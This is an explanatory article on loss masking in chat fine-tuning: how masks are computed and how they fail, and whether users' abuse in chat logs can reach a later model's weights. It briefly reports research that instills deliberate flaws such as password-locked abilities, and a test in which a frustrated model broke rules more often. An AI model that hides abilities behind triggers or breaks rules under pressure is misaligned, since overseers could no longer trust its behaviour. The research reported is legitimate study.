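# Loss masking: which parts of a conversation train a language model

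## How a conversation becomes training data, and the question about mistreatment

When developers train a language model on a conversation, they usually count its errors only on the assistant's words, although the model also reads the user's. This practice is called loss masking. People are often rude to chatbots, and logs of what they type sometimes become training data for later models. If errors on the user's words do not count, the rudeness may have no effect on those models. That depends on what training does with words that a model reads but does not have to predict, and on how many other ways a chat log can affect a model.

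### Tokens, loss and gradients

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, a program picks a token using those probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again. *Chat templates*, a guide to Hugging Face's Transformers software library, treats this as the key to understanding chatbots, since every model of this kind continues a sequence of tokens, whether or not it has been trained for chat.

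Training uses text that already exists, so the right answer is always at hand. At each position the model receives the true earlier tokens, whatever it would have guessed itself, and the loss measures how badly it predicted the token that actually came next:

loss = −ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to it given all the tokens before it. The loss is 1.39 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if that probability is 0.25, 0.11 nats if it is 0.9, and 4.61 nats if it is 0.01. The loss on a whole text is the sum or average of the losses on its tokens. Some developers prefer to report perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss. An average loss of 1.39 nats is a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely options. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) treats the two measures as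 equivalent.

What a model does with a given text depends on its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. The gradient gives, for each weight, the direction and size of the change that would lower the loss. (Mathematicians define the gradient as pointing uphill, which is why the rule has a minus sign.) One training step is then

new weights = old weights − η × gradient

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that the developer chooses.

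A toy example shows how such a step changes a prediction. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.25. The model computes these probabilities from raw scores, one per token. The gradient pushes the correct token's score up in proportion to 1 − 0.25 = 0.75 and each of the other three down in proportion to 0.25. If the scores moved by exactly those amounts, the correct token's probability would rise to about 0.48 and its loss would fall from 1.39 to 0.74 nats. Real steps are far smaller, and they change the weights rather than the scores, so the correction has to pass back through the layers that produced the scores. The model uses the same weights at every position in the text, whoever is speaking.

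A prediction target is a token on which training computes the loss, so training makes the model more likely to produce it. Its conditioning context is the set of tokens the model reads to predict it. In ordinary text, nearly every token is a target and then becomes context for all the tokens after it.

### From base model to chatbot

Training begins with pretraining, by far the largest stage, in which the model predicts every token of a vast body of text, much of it from the web. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, describes modern AI methods as mostly harnessing the intelligence that pretraining produces. The result is a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Mid-training continues pretraining on more carefully selected data, which may include conversations. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model on example conversations so that it learns to reply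 as the assistant in them does. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

The example conversations in fine-tuning can come from hired writers, other models or real users. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) compared twelve such datasets. One of them, ShareGPT, held 168,864 examples from conversations that people had with chatbots and then shared. Other developers had already used ShareGPT data to build the chatbot Vicuna. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same 13-billion-parameter model on each dataset, ShareGPT gave the best average score of any single dataset across their tests.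 So developers have had a practical reason to want logs of real conversations, which contain whatever the users typed.

Before a model can train on a conversation, software has to turn it into one string of tokens using a chat template. The template joins the stored messages, each labeled with its speaker, with fixed markers that show where a turn begins or ends and who is speaking. Even models fine-tuned from the same base model can use different markers, as two Mistral-based chat models do in Hugging Face's guide. According to the guide, such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. The markers are tokens like any others, and the division into speakers exists for the model only as a pattern in the string.

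### A conversation of one hundred tokens

In a short example log, a user pastes in a broken spreadsheet formula, asks for a repair and calls the assistant useless (12 tokens). The assistant replies with a corrected formula (30 tokens). The user says that the formula still fails, that the assistant is an idiot and that someone should delete it (18 tokens). The assistant stays civil, points out a likely cause and asks for the error message (40 tokens). The log has 100 tokens, 30 from the user and 70 from the assistant, not counting the few markers the template would add. Both user messages are hostile turns, meaning that they insult, threaten or torment the assistant, and both also contain an ordinary request.

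The proportions are plausible, though real datasets vary widely. Wang and colleagues report averages for ShareGPT in which replies were about five times as long as prompts, so about 17 of every 100 tokens would be the user's. In Flan V2, a collection that researchers built from existing language-processing tasks, prompts were about eleven times as long as answers.

In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) estimate that 0.90% of user turns mistreated the assistant, or roughly 13,500 of 1.5 million. The turns come from 777,453 English conversations that people held with 25 models between April and August 2023, on a demonstration page for Vicuna and on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare chatbots. A list of hostile phrases, the labels of an OpenAI moderation classifier, or both flagged 4.96% of the turns, but many of those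 flags were false alarms or marked requests for toxic text that was not aimed at the assistant. For their estimate, Zeng and colleagues started from a narrower set of flags and corrected for the share that proved genuine in samples. The estimate includes more than insults, since about half of the phrase list's genuine hits were attempts to coerce the model or press it for illicit content.

Two of their findings fit the example. Flags for insults, threats and similar abuse rose from 0.84% of first turns to 1.25% of twelfth turns. Hostility also tended to persist. If the phrase list flagged one user turn, the odds that it would flag the next were about 27 times higher, with several other features of the exchange held constant. The overall rate may not apply to everyday assistants, because people visit an arena to probe and provoke models.

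### What it could mean for abuse to shape a model

Suppose a developer trains a new model on the hundred-token log, along with many thousands of others. The claim that the user's abuse "shaped" this model could mean at least three things, each of which needs different evidence.

The model might learn to produce abuse. It would then give a higher probability to words like the user's, either when continuing a user's message or, more worryingly, when speaking as the assistant. An experimenter could test for this by having the model write both sides of many conversations and counting the insults on each side.

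The model might instead learn a way of replying to abuse. The assistant in this log stays calm and keeps working on the formula. In another log it might grovel, snap back, or end the conversation, and a model trained on that log could learn to respond the same way. This is a conditional behaviour, which the model shows after a particular kind of message and perhaps nowhere else. To test for it, researchers can send the trained model hostile and polite versions of the same request, compare the answers, and repeat the comparison with a model that never trained on such logs.

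In the weakest sense, the abuse made a difference if the final weights differ at all from what they would otherwise have been. To test this, one could compare two training runs that match in every detail, including the order of the data and all 70 assistant tokens, except that the user's 30 tokens contain the insults in one run and make the same requests politely in the other. A misplaced comma could also make a difference in this sense, and a difference in the weights may never affect anything the model writes.

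Learning to produce abuse, or to answer it in a certain way, must change a model's weights, but the weights could also change without the model learning either. Much of the disagreement over whether mistreatment "gets into" a model seems to come from switching between these three meanings of the phrase.

### Why people want to know

*The hidden cost of our lies to AI*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, already raises this worry about small deceptions, such as promising a chatbot a $200 tip that never arrives or threatening that a kitten will die if the formatting is wrong. The essay argues that many of these conversations enter the training data of future systems, where they become part of an "implicit manual" to human behaviour, though most people assume that a conversation has no lasting effect once they close the tab. It predicts that AIs will trust people less as a result. Researchers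 may one day want an AI to reveal something about itself in return for a promise, and an AI trained on data full of broken promises would have little reason to accept.

The essay's most vivid evidence, however, concerns a different route. After the journalist Kevin Roose published an account of his disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Sydney chatbot in 2023, other companies' models produced hostile remarks about him, and Meta's Llama 3 wrote a long rant that ended with a declaration of hatred. Those models could have learned of the episode from published articles, so the example doesn't show whether a private log that no one publishes or discusses would have a similar effect.

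The best experimental evidence for this kind of concern has the same gap. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, fine-tuned copies of one open model, Qwen3-32B, on invented documents such as news articles, research papers and forum threads. The sets of documents covered the same 1,625 scenarios of AI use but ascribed different motives to the users. Copies trained on accounts of exploitative users suspected bad intent behind 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for the other copies. The models also played a game in which a player hands over money in the hope of getting some back. When the partner had a record of exploitation, the copies trained on exploitative users sent 8 cents out of $10 to a person and $7.19 to a random device with an identical record. The models' stated beliefs about users shifted even when such documents made up only 1% of the training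 tokens. The experiment is strong evidence that training on documents about people can change how a model treats them. But these documents describe users from the outside, which makes them a different kind of text from a hostile turn in a chat log.

People who think AI systems might be conscious, and so might matter morally, have an ethical reason to ask whether the effects of cruelty end with the conversation or carry over into later models. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* that welfare should not concern only ethicists, because a model can have states that resemble good or bad welfare and change its behavior, whatever its moral status. In their tests on Google's Gemma 3 27B, repeatedly rejecting the model's answers raised several indicators of frustration and made the model more likely to break rules. That effect comes from the text in the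 model's context, and the weights don't change. It would outlast the conversation only if training on the log, or on others like it, made a later model more prone to react in the same way.

Others share a similar concern without assuming that AIs can be harmed. *Considerations regarding being nice to AIs*, by Ali and a co-author, makes a pragmatic case that because models imitate human reciprocity, treating them well may lead them to behave better, whether or not they feel anything. The post cites an April 2025 YouGov survey in which 10% of Americans said that current AIs are conscious, while 46% said that people should be polite to chatbots. It also gives reasons for doubt, including that one model's tendencies may not pass to its successor, and that training for results may erase habits learned from imitating text. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment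 Problem* (2026) is more hopeful about the same mechanism. It urges people to cooperate visibly with AI systems, because future systems could draw on those dialogues as training material when working out their relationship with humanity.

### The argument from masking

All of these hopes and fears assume that what users type can reach the weights. There is a short argument that it cannot, at least where chat logs are concerned:

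1. Logs of users' conversations reach a model through supervised fine-tuning.
2. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss falls only on the assistant's tokens.
3. A model does not learn to imitate text that carries no loss.
4. Text that a model does not learn to imitate leaves no trace in its weights.

Therefore, users' mistreatment of an AI does not shape the weights of later models.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned on real user logs, as in premise 1, and used a loss mask, as in premise 2. A loss mask is a list of ones and zeros that marks which tokens count. For the hundred-token log, such a mask keeps the assistant's 70 tokens in the sum and drops the user's 30, including the insults. The sum then doesn't reward the model for predicting that a user will call it an idiot. This makes it easy to conclude that the insults might as well not have been in the file.

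The premises are different kinds of claims, however. Premise 1 is about what companies do with their data, and the conclusion follows only if it means that logs enter training only through supervised fine-tuning. Premise 2 describes a convention, which a developer can drop by changing a setting. Premise 3 is about how learning generalises, so experiments can test it. Premise 4 can be checked against the mathematics of the gradient.

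Which premises a person needs also depends on what worries them. Someone who worries only that chatbots will learn to insult people can stop at premise 3. Premise 4 is needed for the much stronger claim that the weights come out the same whether the user was cruel or kind, and that a model therefore learns nothing from these logs about how to respond to cruelty.

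## What a loss mask is and how it is computed

Premise 2 of that argument, that the loss in supervised fine-tuning falls only on the assistant's tokens, holds when developers apply a loss mask. If mₜ is the mask's entry for token xₜ (1 if the token counts, 0 if it doesn't), the loss on the conversation is

loss = −[ Σ mₜ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ] / Σ mₜ

Both sums run over all the tokens, but only tokens whose mask entry is 1 contribute. The numerator adds up their log-probabilities, and the denominator counts them. If every entry is 1, the result is the ordinary average loss used in pretraining.

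Developers agree more on the numerator of this fraction than on the denominator. Sebastian Raschka, who writes guides to building language models, divides by the number of unmasked tokens, as above. Wang and colleagues wrote the loss as a sum, without dividing it, for the chat models they fine-tuned in 2023, and Thinking Machines, the company behind the training service Tinker, also uses a sum. NVIDIA divides by the number of unmasked tokens in a whole batch of conversations, according to *Stage 1*, a guide to fine-tuning its Nemotron 3 Nano model. Every assistant token in the batch then counts equally, so a conversation with 700 of them has ten times the weight of one with 70. The choice of denominator affects how much each conversation counts, but not which tokens the model is trained to predict.

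### Masked tokens stay visible

A loss mask is easy to confuse with an attention mask. Attention lets a model use earlier tokens when it makes a prediction, and an attention mask controls which tokens it can use. A loss mask only controls which predictions count toward the loss.

Both kinds of mask appear in a patch by a contributor named H to the chat template of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In the patch's test conversation, the user types "hi" and the assistant produces some brief reasoning and the answer "Hello". The exchange is 21 tokens long, including its markers. The attention mask is 1 for all of them. The corrected loss mask is 0 for the five tokens of the user's turn and 1 for the sixteen of the assistant's. Training on this example wouldn't teach the model to write "hi", but the model would still use "hi" as context when predicting each token of the reply.

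In the formula, setting mₜ to 0 removes the term for predicting the user's token from the sum, but the token still appears to the right of the bar in the term for every later token. When the model predicts the first word of its second reply in the hundred-token log, its input is all 60 tokens before that word, including both insults, so masked messages can still affect the weights.

Masking reduces computation only slightly, because the model still has to process the user's message to predict the reply. According to Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, the guide to the fine-tuning tool in the company's TRL library, the tool by default skips the last step for masked tokens, in which the model turns its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

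Training software does hide some tokens from each other, to keep separate conversations apart. Conversations vary in length, so NVIDIA packs several of them into one sequence of 4,096 tokens and records where each begins. The attention mask then stops tokens in one conversation from drawing on tokens in another. A user's insults still affect the assistant's reply to that user, but not the other conversations in the same sequence.

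An insult that ends the conversation is an exception. Suppose the user reads the assistant's second reply, types one more insult and leaves. The model predicts each token only from earlier ones, and no assistant token follows the insult, so no target depends on it. If next-token prediction is the only loss, deleting the message would leave the masked loss and its gradient unchanged.

### From a stored chat to a mask

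Each message in a stored chat has a role, such as system (the developer's instructions), user, assistant or tool. NVIDIA's pipeline applies the chat template, splits the resulting string into chunks, labels each chunk with its role and converts the chunks into tokens. Tokens from assistant chunks get a 1 in the mask, and tokens from system and user chunks get a 0.

A training program can easily lose track of the roles. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* describes a natural way to write one, in which the developer converts the whole conversation into tokens only at the end. By then the program has no record of which tokens the assistant wrote and which came from a tool, so the developer must use the role markers to recover the boundaries. Raschka warns against doing this with a plain search for a word like "assistant", which may also occur inside a message. If a user wrote "you are the worst assistant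 I have ever used", the search could treat the rest of the sentence as a reply and make it a training target.

The software then applies the mask to a second list, the labels, which starts as a copy of the tokens and holds the right answer for each position. Wherever the mask is 0, the software overwrites the label with −100, a number that no real token has. It doesn't change the tokens that the model reads. PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, skips positions labeled −100 by default, both when it adds up the losses and when it counts tokens for the average.

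The labels also have to shift by one position, because at each token the model predicts the next one. For example, if the sequence is A B C D E and the assistant's reply starts at C, the mask for the tokens themselves is 0 0 1 1 1. At these positions, the model predicts B, C, D, E and whatever follows E, so the mask has to move one place to the left and become 0 1 1 1 0. The prediction of C, which the model makes at B, then counts toward the loss.

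AgentScope's guide *Chat Supervised Fine-Tuning (SFT)* gets the same result by dropping the first entry from both the tokens and the mask. NVIDIA's guide is meant to do the same, but its diagram moves the mask to the right, to 0 0 0 1 1, which would leave out C and D and count the empty slot after E. Raschka describes a related mistake, shifting the labels by hand when the training software already does so.

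An off-by-one error in the mask is unlikely to include an insult in the loss. If the mask for the hundred-token log weren't shifted, training would skip the first token of each reply and teach the model to produce the marker that opens the user's next turn, but the user's words would still be excluded from the loss.

### How much of the loss the user's words carry

Suppose that in the hundred-token log, the model's loss is 3.0 nats on each user token and 1.0 nats on each assistant token. These numbers are illustrative, though user messages are plausibly harder to predict than an assistant's fluent replies, since a user can type anything. The table compares no mask, a full mask and a compromise with a prompt loss weight of 0.01, which means the mask entries for the user's tokens are 0.01 instead of 0.

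| Treatment of the user's 30 tokens | User's part (nats) | Assistant's part (nats) | User's share of the loss | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 90 | 70 | 56% | 1.60 |
| Prompt loss weight of 0.01 | 0.9 | 70 | 1.3% | 1.01 |
| Full mask | 0 | 70 | 0% | 1.00 |

The user wrote 30% of the tokens, but without a mask those tokens account for 56% of the loss. The prompt's share can be much larger when requests are long. In Raschka's example of a 1,000-token prompt with a 50-token answer, about 95% of the terms in an unmasked loss come from the prompt. Whether masking those terms produces a better model has to be tested by experiment.

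The compromise takes a little more programming, because the −100 label can only exclude a token from the loss completely, not reduce its weight. Raschka computes the loss on each token separately, multiplies each loss by the token's weight and then takes the average.

In the table, the average loss falls from 1.60 to 1.00 although the model is the same in every row. A lower training loss after a developer turns masking on therefore doesn't show that the model has improved, and Raschka recommends comparing models' answers to new instructions. Masking also increases each assistant token's weight in the average from one hundredth to one seventieth.

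A token's share of the loss can differ from its share of the gradient. The push on the correct token's score is 1 minus its probability, as in the four-token example earlier. A loss of 3.0 nats means a probability of about 0.05 and a push of 0.95, while a loss of 1.0 nats means a probability of about 0.37 and a push of 0.63. A user token here therefore has three times the loss of an assistant token but only 1.5 times the push. Over the whole log, the user's tokens account for about 39% of these pushes, compared with 56% of the loss. The 39% figure applies only to the scores. Some pushes reinforce each other in the weights and others cancel out, so no single percentage measures the user's influence on an unmasked training step.

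### What counts as the assistant's words

A loss mask depends on who wrote each token and where the token appears in the conversation, not on what the token means.

A token's mask depends on whose turn it appears in, even when the words are quoted. The assistant never repeats the insults in the hundred-token log, but suppose its second reply began, "You called me an idiot, and I can see why you're frustrated." The user's "idiot" would have a mask of 0 and the assistant's would have a mask of 1, so training would make the model more likely to write the word at that point in a reply. The assistant's words are also targets when it translates an abusive message or writes a nasty email at the user's request. If a user pastes the assistant's apology back into the chat to mock it, the pasted apology is not a target, although a model wrote it.

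This is more likely to matter when a model writes a reasoning trace, the notes that many recent models produce before they answer. A model often begins its trace by restating the user's message, and for this log it might write that the user is angry, has called the assistant an idiot and still needs the formula fixed. *Mellum 2 Technical Report* (Kojic, Bondyrev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding model that the software company JetBrains trained in two versions, one of which reasons before it answers. For that version, the loss covers the reasoning trace as well as the final reply. The model is therefore trained to predict any abuse that a trace repeats or describes, even though the developers masked every user message. Such descriptions also resemble Kumar and colleagues' invented documents about exploitative users more closely than a raw insult does.

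So premise 2 can be true even if some of the user's words still count toward the loss when the assistant repeats them. It is a separate question whether a model that learns to quote an insult in context could later produce it unprompted.

#### The markers around a reply

The token that ends the assistant's turn normally has a mask of 1, because the model has to learn when to stop. The marker that opens the turn usually has a mask of 0, because the application adds it before the model starts writing. Hugging Face's training template for the LFM2 models follows this convention, while H's patch for gpt-oss counts the opening marker as part of the reply. Either choice can work, and neither trains the model to produce the user's words.

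#### Every reply or only the last

The hundred-token log has two replies, one of 30 tokens and one of 40. A developer can include both in the loss, which gives 70 targets, or only the last, which gives 40. In the second case, the first reply becomes context, like the user's messages.

Kojic and colleagues did both when they trained Mellum 2. They trained the direct-answer version on every assistant turn and the reasoning version on only the last turn of each example. For the reasoning version, they made up to five examples from each conversation by moving the target from one reply to the next. They left out conversations without a reasoning trace, so the log would first need traces added. It would then become two examples. In the first, the model reads the opening message and learns the 30-token reply. In the second, it reads the first 60 tokens and learns the 40-token reply. All 70 assistant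 tokens are still targets, but the model processes the user's first insult twice.

XTuner's *Chat Template Description*, from the documentation of another training library, explains that only the last assistant message counts toward the loss in conversations with reasoning. This matters if, for example, the assistant grovels in its first reply to abuse and recovers in its second. Loss on every turn would teach the model both responses, while loss on the last turn would teach it only to recover after it had already grovelled.

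Developers can also choose which individual replies to train on. A user's post on OpenAI's forum, *How to assign weights during chat based fine tuning?*, quotes the company's documentation as saying that its fine-tuning service trains on all assistant messages by default. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning best practices* explains that customers can leave an assistant message out of the loss by giving it a weight of 0. A developer could do this to a reply that insults the user back and keep the rest of the conversation. The model would still read the insulting reply as context for later ones.

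#### Text from tools

When an assistant uses a tool to search the web or open a customer's email, Raschka's rule is that its request should normally count toward the loss and the result should not, because the application supplies the result. An abusive email that arrives through a tool is therefore masked, just as an abusive user message would be. If the assistant copies a sentence from the email into its next request, for instance to search for earlier complaints, that copy counts toward the loss.

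### How masking fails in practice

Some mistakes in computing the mask make the user's words into targets, which trains the model to produce users' insults. Others leave a conversation with no targets, so the model learns nothing from it.

In version 1.12.0 of TRL, Hugging Face's trainer computes the loss on the entire conversation by default when the data is a list of messages, so the user's words become targets too. The developer can prevent this by turning on a setting called `assistant_only_loss`, which the quick-start code in the guide leaves off. If the developer stores the same data as pairs of prompts and completions, the trainer computes the loss only on the completion by default. For the hundred-token log, the trainer could therefore compute the loss on all 100 tokens if the log is a list of messages, on the assistant's 70 tokens if the setting is on, or on the 40 tokens of the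 last reply if the log is saved as a pair with everything before that reply as the prompt.

In *Automatic -100 masking of the questions in Labels*, a thread on Hugging Face's forum, a developer describes asking an AI model how to mask the user's questions. The model first recommended a tool that TRL had since removed, and then a setting that works only for prompts and completions, although the developer's data was a list of messages. The developer printed the 61 labels of one example and found that none of them was −100, so the system message and the user's question were both targets. Nothing in the training run would have revealed this.

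An error message can lead to the same result. In another thread, *SFTTrainerflags blocks assistant_only_loss=True*, a developer wanted to train the model Qwen3.5-4B-Base on text alone. Because the model can also process images, TRL blocked training on assistant messages only and showed an error message with instructions to turn that setting off. Following those instructions with a list of messages would have trained the model to predict users' messages. The developer instead asked for help and solved the problem by giving the trainer a text-only tokenizer (the program that converts text into tokens).

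Missing markers usually cause the opposite failure. To train on assistant messages only, TRL needs a chat template with instructions that mark where the assistant's text begins and ends, and Hugging Face acknowledges that most templates lack them. Before H's patch, the software printed a warning for gpt-oss and returned a mask of 21 zeros, so the example had no targets. The patch fixed this by adding two lines to the template. TRL now substitutes corrected templates for many common model families, including gpt-oss, but developers who use other models have to make the change themselves. The bug report *apply_chat_template method not working correctly for llama 3 tokenizer* shows that a template can contain the right instructions and still produce a mask of zeros.

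The model learns nothing from an example with no targets. Such an example can also break the calculation, because the formula then divides zero by zero. Raschka advises developers to make sure every batch contains at least one target, and NVIDIA's guide lists conversations with no assistant content among its common errors.

Truncation can also remove a long conversation's targets. By default, TRL keeps the first 1,024 tokens of an example and drops the rest. If a user opens with an insult and 1,500 tokens of pasted spreadsheet data, only the user's words remain, so the example has no targets with a mask and only user-written targets without one. The cut may also fall between a hostile message and its reply. Like a parting insult, the message then has no reply after it, so a masked loss doesn't depend on it. Zeng and colleagues found that flags for abuse became more common in later turns,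 so truncation may remove a disproportionate share of the abuse.

Other developers avoid this default, with different side effects. NVIDIA's pipeline doesn't shorten conversations unless the developer sets a limit. Kojic and colleagues dropped examples that did not fit into their packed sequences. Wang and colleagues split long ShareGPT conversations into blocks of at most 2,048 tokens. If an insult fell in one block and the reply to it in the next, the model would learn the reply without the insult that provoked it.

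### How to check a mask

The most direct check is to take a batch just before training, keep the tokens whose label isn't −100 and turn them back into text. For the hundred-token log, the result should be the assistant's two replies, each with its end-of-turn marker. If the word "idiot" appears, the developer needs to check whether the mask is wrong or the assistant was quoting the user.

Raschka suggests printing four aligned rows that show each token's position, the token itself, its label and whether it counts toward the loss. Shifting errors show up at the first and last tokens of each reply, and the rows show whether those tokens are targets. A developer can also automate this check across a whole dataset. The model card for *qwen3.6 27b lora 1000ex da250 t1t3 numina750*, a fine-tuned version of an open model, reports that 81.7% of the training tokens carried loss and that no example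 had a user or system token among its targets. The developer wrote a separate masking program because the model's template lacked the markers that TRL needs.

Someone who has the finished model but not the training data can test whether training masked user turns by having the model generate some. The tester prompts the model with a string that ends with the marker for the start of a user's turn, lets it continue, and repeats this a few hundred times. If training had no mask, the model was trained directly to predict what users in the logs wrote, so the messages it generates should resemble theirs in topic, phrasing and rudeness.

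Pretraining already teaches models to imitate many kinds of people, though, so a convincing or even hostile user message doesn't show that the mask was missing. The tester should give the same prompts to the model from before fine-tuning and look for a change towards the style of the logs. If some of the logs are available, measuring each model's loss on their user turns is more precise. A drop from 3.0 to 2.0 nats per user token, for example, would be strong evidence that those tokens had been targets. A small change would be harder to interpret, since fine-tuning on the replies alone changes weights that the model also uses to predict the user.

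## Why developers mask user messages, and when they do not

Developers mask user messages mainly because they want a chatbot to answer users and have little use for one that writes users' messages. Without a mask, according to Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), the model learns to complete users' queries when it should be learning to reply well. *Maistros* (2026), a report on a Greek-language model, similarly says that masking keeps the model from learning the distribution of user and system prompts, meaning which prompts are likely and how people word them.

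Developers also mask prompts to keep the model from using capacity to predict them. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), which describes a small model for Luganda, a language of Uganda, gives this reason. A model has a limited number of weights, and changes that help it predict one kind of text can make it worse at another. The limit is tightest in low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. Repetition adds to the waste, because the same system message may open thousands of conversations, and a model trained without the mask would practice predicting it each time, perhaps until it memorized the message.

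The case for masking tool results is similar. *What Broke & Why*, a 2026 guide to training models after pretraining, warns that loss on these results teaches a model to make up what its environment returns. A shopping agent might invent prices and confirmation pages that no website sent. The guide adds that the training loss would still fall smoothly, so the developer would see nothing wrong.

### A common mistake in research

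The alignment researcher Sam Marks says that training on unmasked user messages is by far the most common mistake he sees in experimental alignment work, and that he runs into it in almost every project he supervises. Alignment researchers often want to teach a model one narrow response, such as refusing to tell jokes, and then study what else changes. If the model has also learned to write the users' requests, they can't tell which of the two caused a change.

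Marks also describes a friend who made this mistake in 2021 while training a customer-service model. During a demonstration for a potential customer, the model made an extremely inappropriate sexual comment. The friend eventually worked out that a user had once said it to the model.

If that diagnosis is right, abuse directly shaped this model, which learned a user's offensive words and repeated them as the assistant. But the story is secondhand, and Marks gives no details of the model, its training data or how often the remark appeared there. He doesn't mention a masked version trained for comparison, or explain how the model came to repeat a user's remark in the assistant's role. A model trained on both sides of a conversation has to use the role markers to tell them apart, and this one may have done so badly.

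One reader doubted that unmasked training is generally a mistake, arguing that models often improve when they also train on related side tasks and that pretraining depends on this. When asked whether he meant deployed products or only experiments, Marks said he had mainly been thinking of research. He would be mildly surprised if the mistake often caused strange behavior in ordinary commercial use, so he doesn't seem to regard his friend's experience as typical.

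Others in the discussion had seen effects of masking in their own research. One trains models with deliberate flaws, such as models that show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. This researcher found that computing loss only on the assistant's tokens made it easier to instill the flaw without damaging the model's other abilities, and thought the mask mattered most with long system prompts. Another found out by accident that a model had been trained without a mask. An interpretability tool, which examines a model's internal activity, showed that the model was making oddly strong predictions about how the human would behave before the human had written anything.

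### Does masking produce a better model?

If predicting prompts were only a waste, unmasked training should do worse on every test. In several experiments it has done better.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7B twice on each of seven datasets, once with the usual mask and once with loss on the prompts as well, excluding the template's markers. They tested the models on 18 standard language tasks and on AlpacaEval, which uses GPT-4 to measure how often a model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the result for masked training first, then unmasked.

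| Fine-tuning data | Examples | Average on 18 tasks | Safety and helpfulness tasks | AlpacaEval wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpaGasus Alpaca 5k | 5,305 | 45.3 → 47.5 | 47.7 → 44.6 | 16.3 → 19.5 |
| AlpaGasus Dolly 3k | 2,996 | 46.6 → 49.0 | 43.7 → 45.3 | 13.4 → 15.1 |
| AlpaGasus Dolly 9k | 9,229 | 45.5 → 48.0 | 42.7 → 44.0 | 21.5 → 30.8 |
| LESS TydiQA | 13,533 | 48.2 → 48.7 | 55.1 → 54.1 | 5.1 → 10.1 |
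| LESS MMLU Chat | 13,533 | 47.2 → 47.8 | 55.4 → 52.6 | 4.4 → 9.8 |
| LESS BBH ICL | 13,533 | 48.3 → 49.2 | 42.1 → 50.3 | 36.2 → 44.2 |
| LIMA | 1,030 | 48.8 → 49.6 | 43.3 → 43.5 | 33.1 → 32.9 |

Including the prompts in the loss raised the task average for all seven datasets and the AlpacaEval score for six. On LESS MMLU Chat, the AlpacaEval score more than doubled to 9.8%, still far below the 79% achieved by Meta's chat version of the model.

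The gains were largest when prompts were long and answers short, or when there were few examples. Shi and colleagues think that a model with so few answer tokens to learn from starts to memorize them, and that also training it to predict the prompts counteracts this. Their measurements on LIMA fit that explanation. The model trained without masking had a slightly higher loss on the answers in its own training examples (1.45 against 1.37) but a lower loss on answers from another dataset (1.17 against 1.32). Shi and colleagues say they are not proposing to replace the usual method.

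Ordinary chat logs don't fit these conditions well. In the hundred-token log, the user wrote 30 tokens and the assistant 70, and in ShareGPT the average ratio was about one to five. Shi and colleagues saw smaller gains on Tulu V2, a large dataset whose prompts are about half as long as its answers, than on a science dataset whose prompts are 25 times as long as its answers.

#### Weights between zero and one

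OpenAI's fine-tuning service used to have a prompt loss weight, with a default of 0.01. OpenAI said in its documentation that the weight could stabilize training when answers were short. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, found no earlier study that had tested this claim, and researchers who had used the setting reported values from 0 to 0.5. OpenAI removed the setting in January 2024 without giving a reason.

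To test it, they trained two 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets with ten weights, 60 runs in all, and scored each run on thirteen benchmarks. For the two datasets whose answers were longer than their prompts, they found no significant relationship between the weight and performance. For the third, whose answers were about a twelfth as long as its prompts, performance rose and then fell as the weight increased, and the predicted best weight was 0.242. In the hundred-token log, if each user token again has three times the loss of an assistant token, that weight would give the user's 30 tokens about 24% of the total loss, compared with 1.3% at OpenAI's default. Small weights above zero made the training loss less stable, which contradicts OpenAI's explanation.

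The short-answer dataset provides limited evidence about chat logs because it was made by reversing many examples in an existing dataset, so that the model read the answer and had to work out the instruction. Most of the prompt text had therefore originally been answers, and loss on it gave the model practice in writing answers. This may be why long-answer benchmarks improved by about 20 points and did best with a prompt-loss weight near 1, while multiple-choice and short-answer benchmarks improved by less than two points. Loss on what people type to a chatbot could have a quite different effect.

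Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, varied the loss weight on replies as well as prompts, using values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2 for each. They fine-tuned five models on three datasets with every combination except 0 for both, producing 525 models. The usual setting, 0 for prompts and 1 for replies, never gave the best average over five benchmarks. A weight of 1 on both was best in only one of the 15 pairings of model and dataset. The best results generally came from a prompt weight of 0 to 0.5 and a reply weight of 0.5 to 1, and the best combination in each pairing beat the usual setting by 6.55% on average.

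This is weaker evidence against masking than it appears. A run with a prompt weight of 0 and a reply weight of 0.6 counts as a departure from the usual setting, although it also masks the prompt completely. When Chatterjee and colleagues looked at each benchmark separately, a prompt weight of 0 was still best in 32 of 75 cases. The 6.55% is also the gain of the best of 35 combinations over one fixed combination, on the same benchmarks used to choose the best, so chance alone would produce some gain. In more than half of the pairings, the gain was under 3%.

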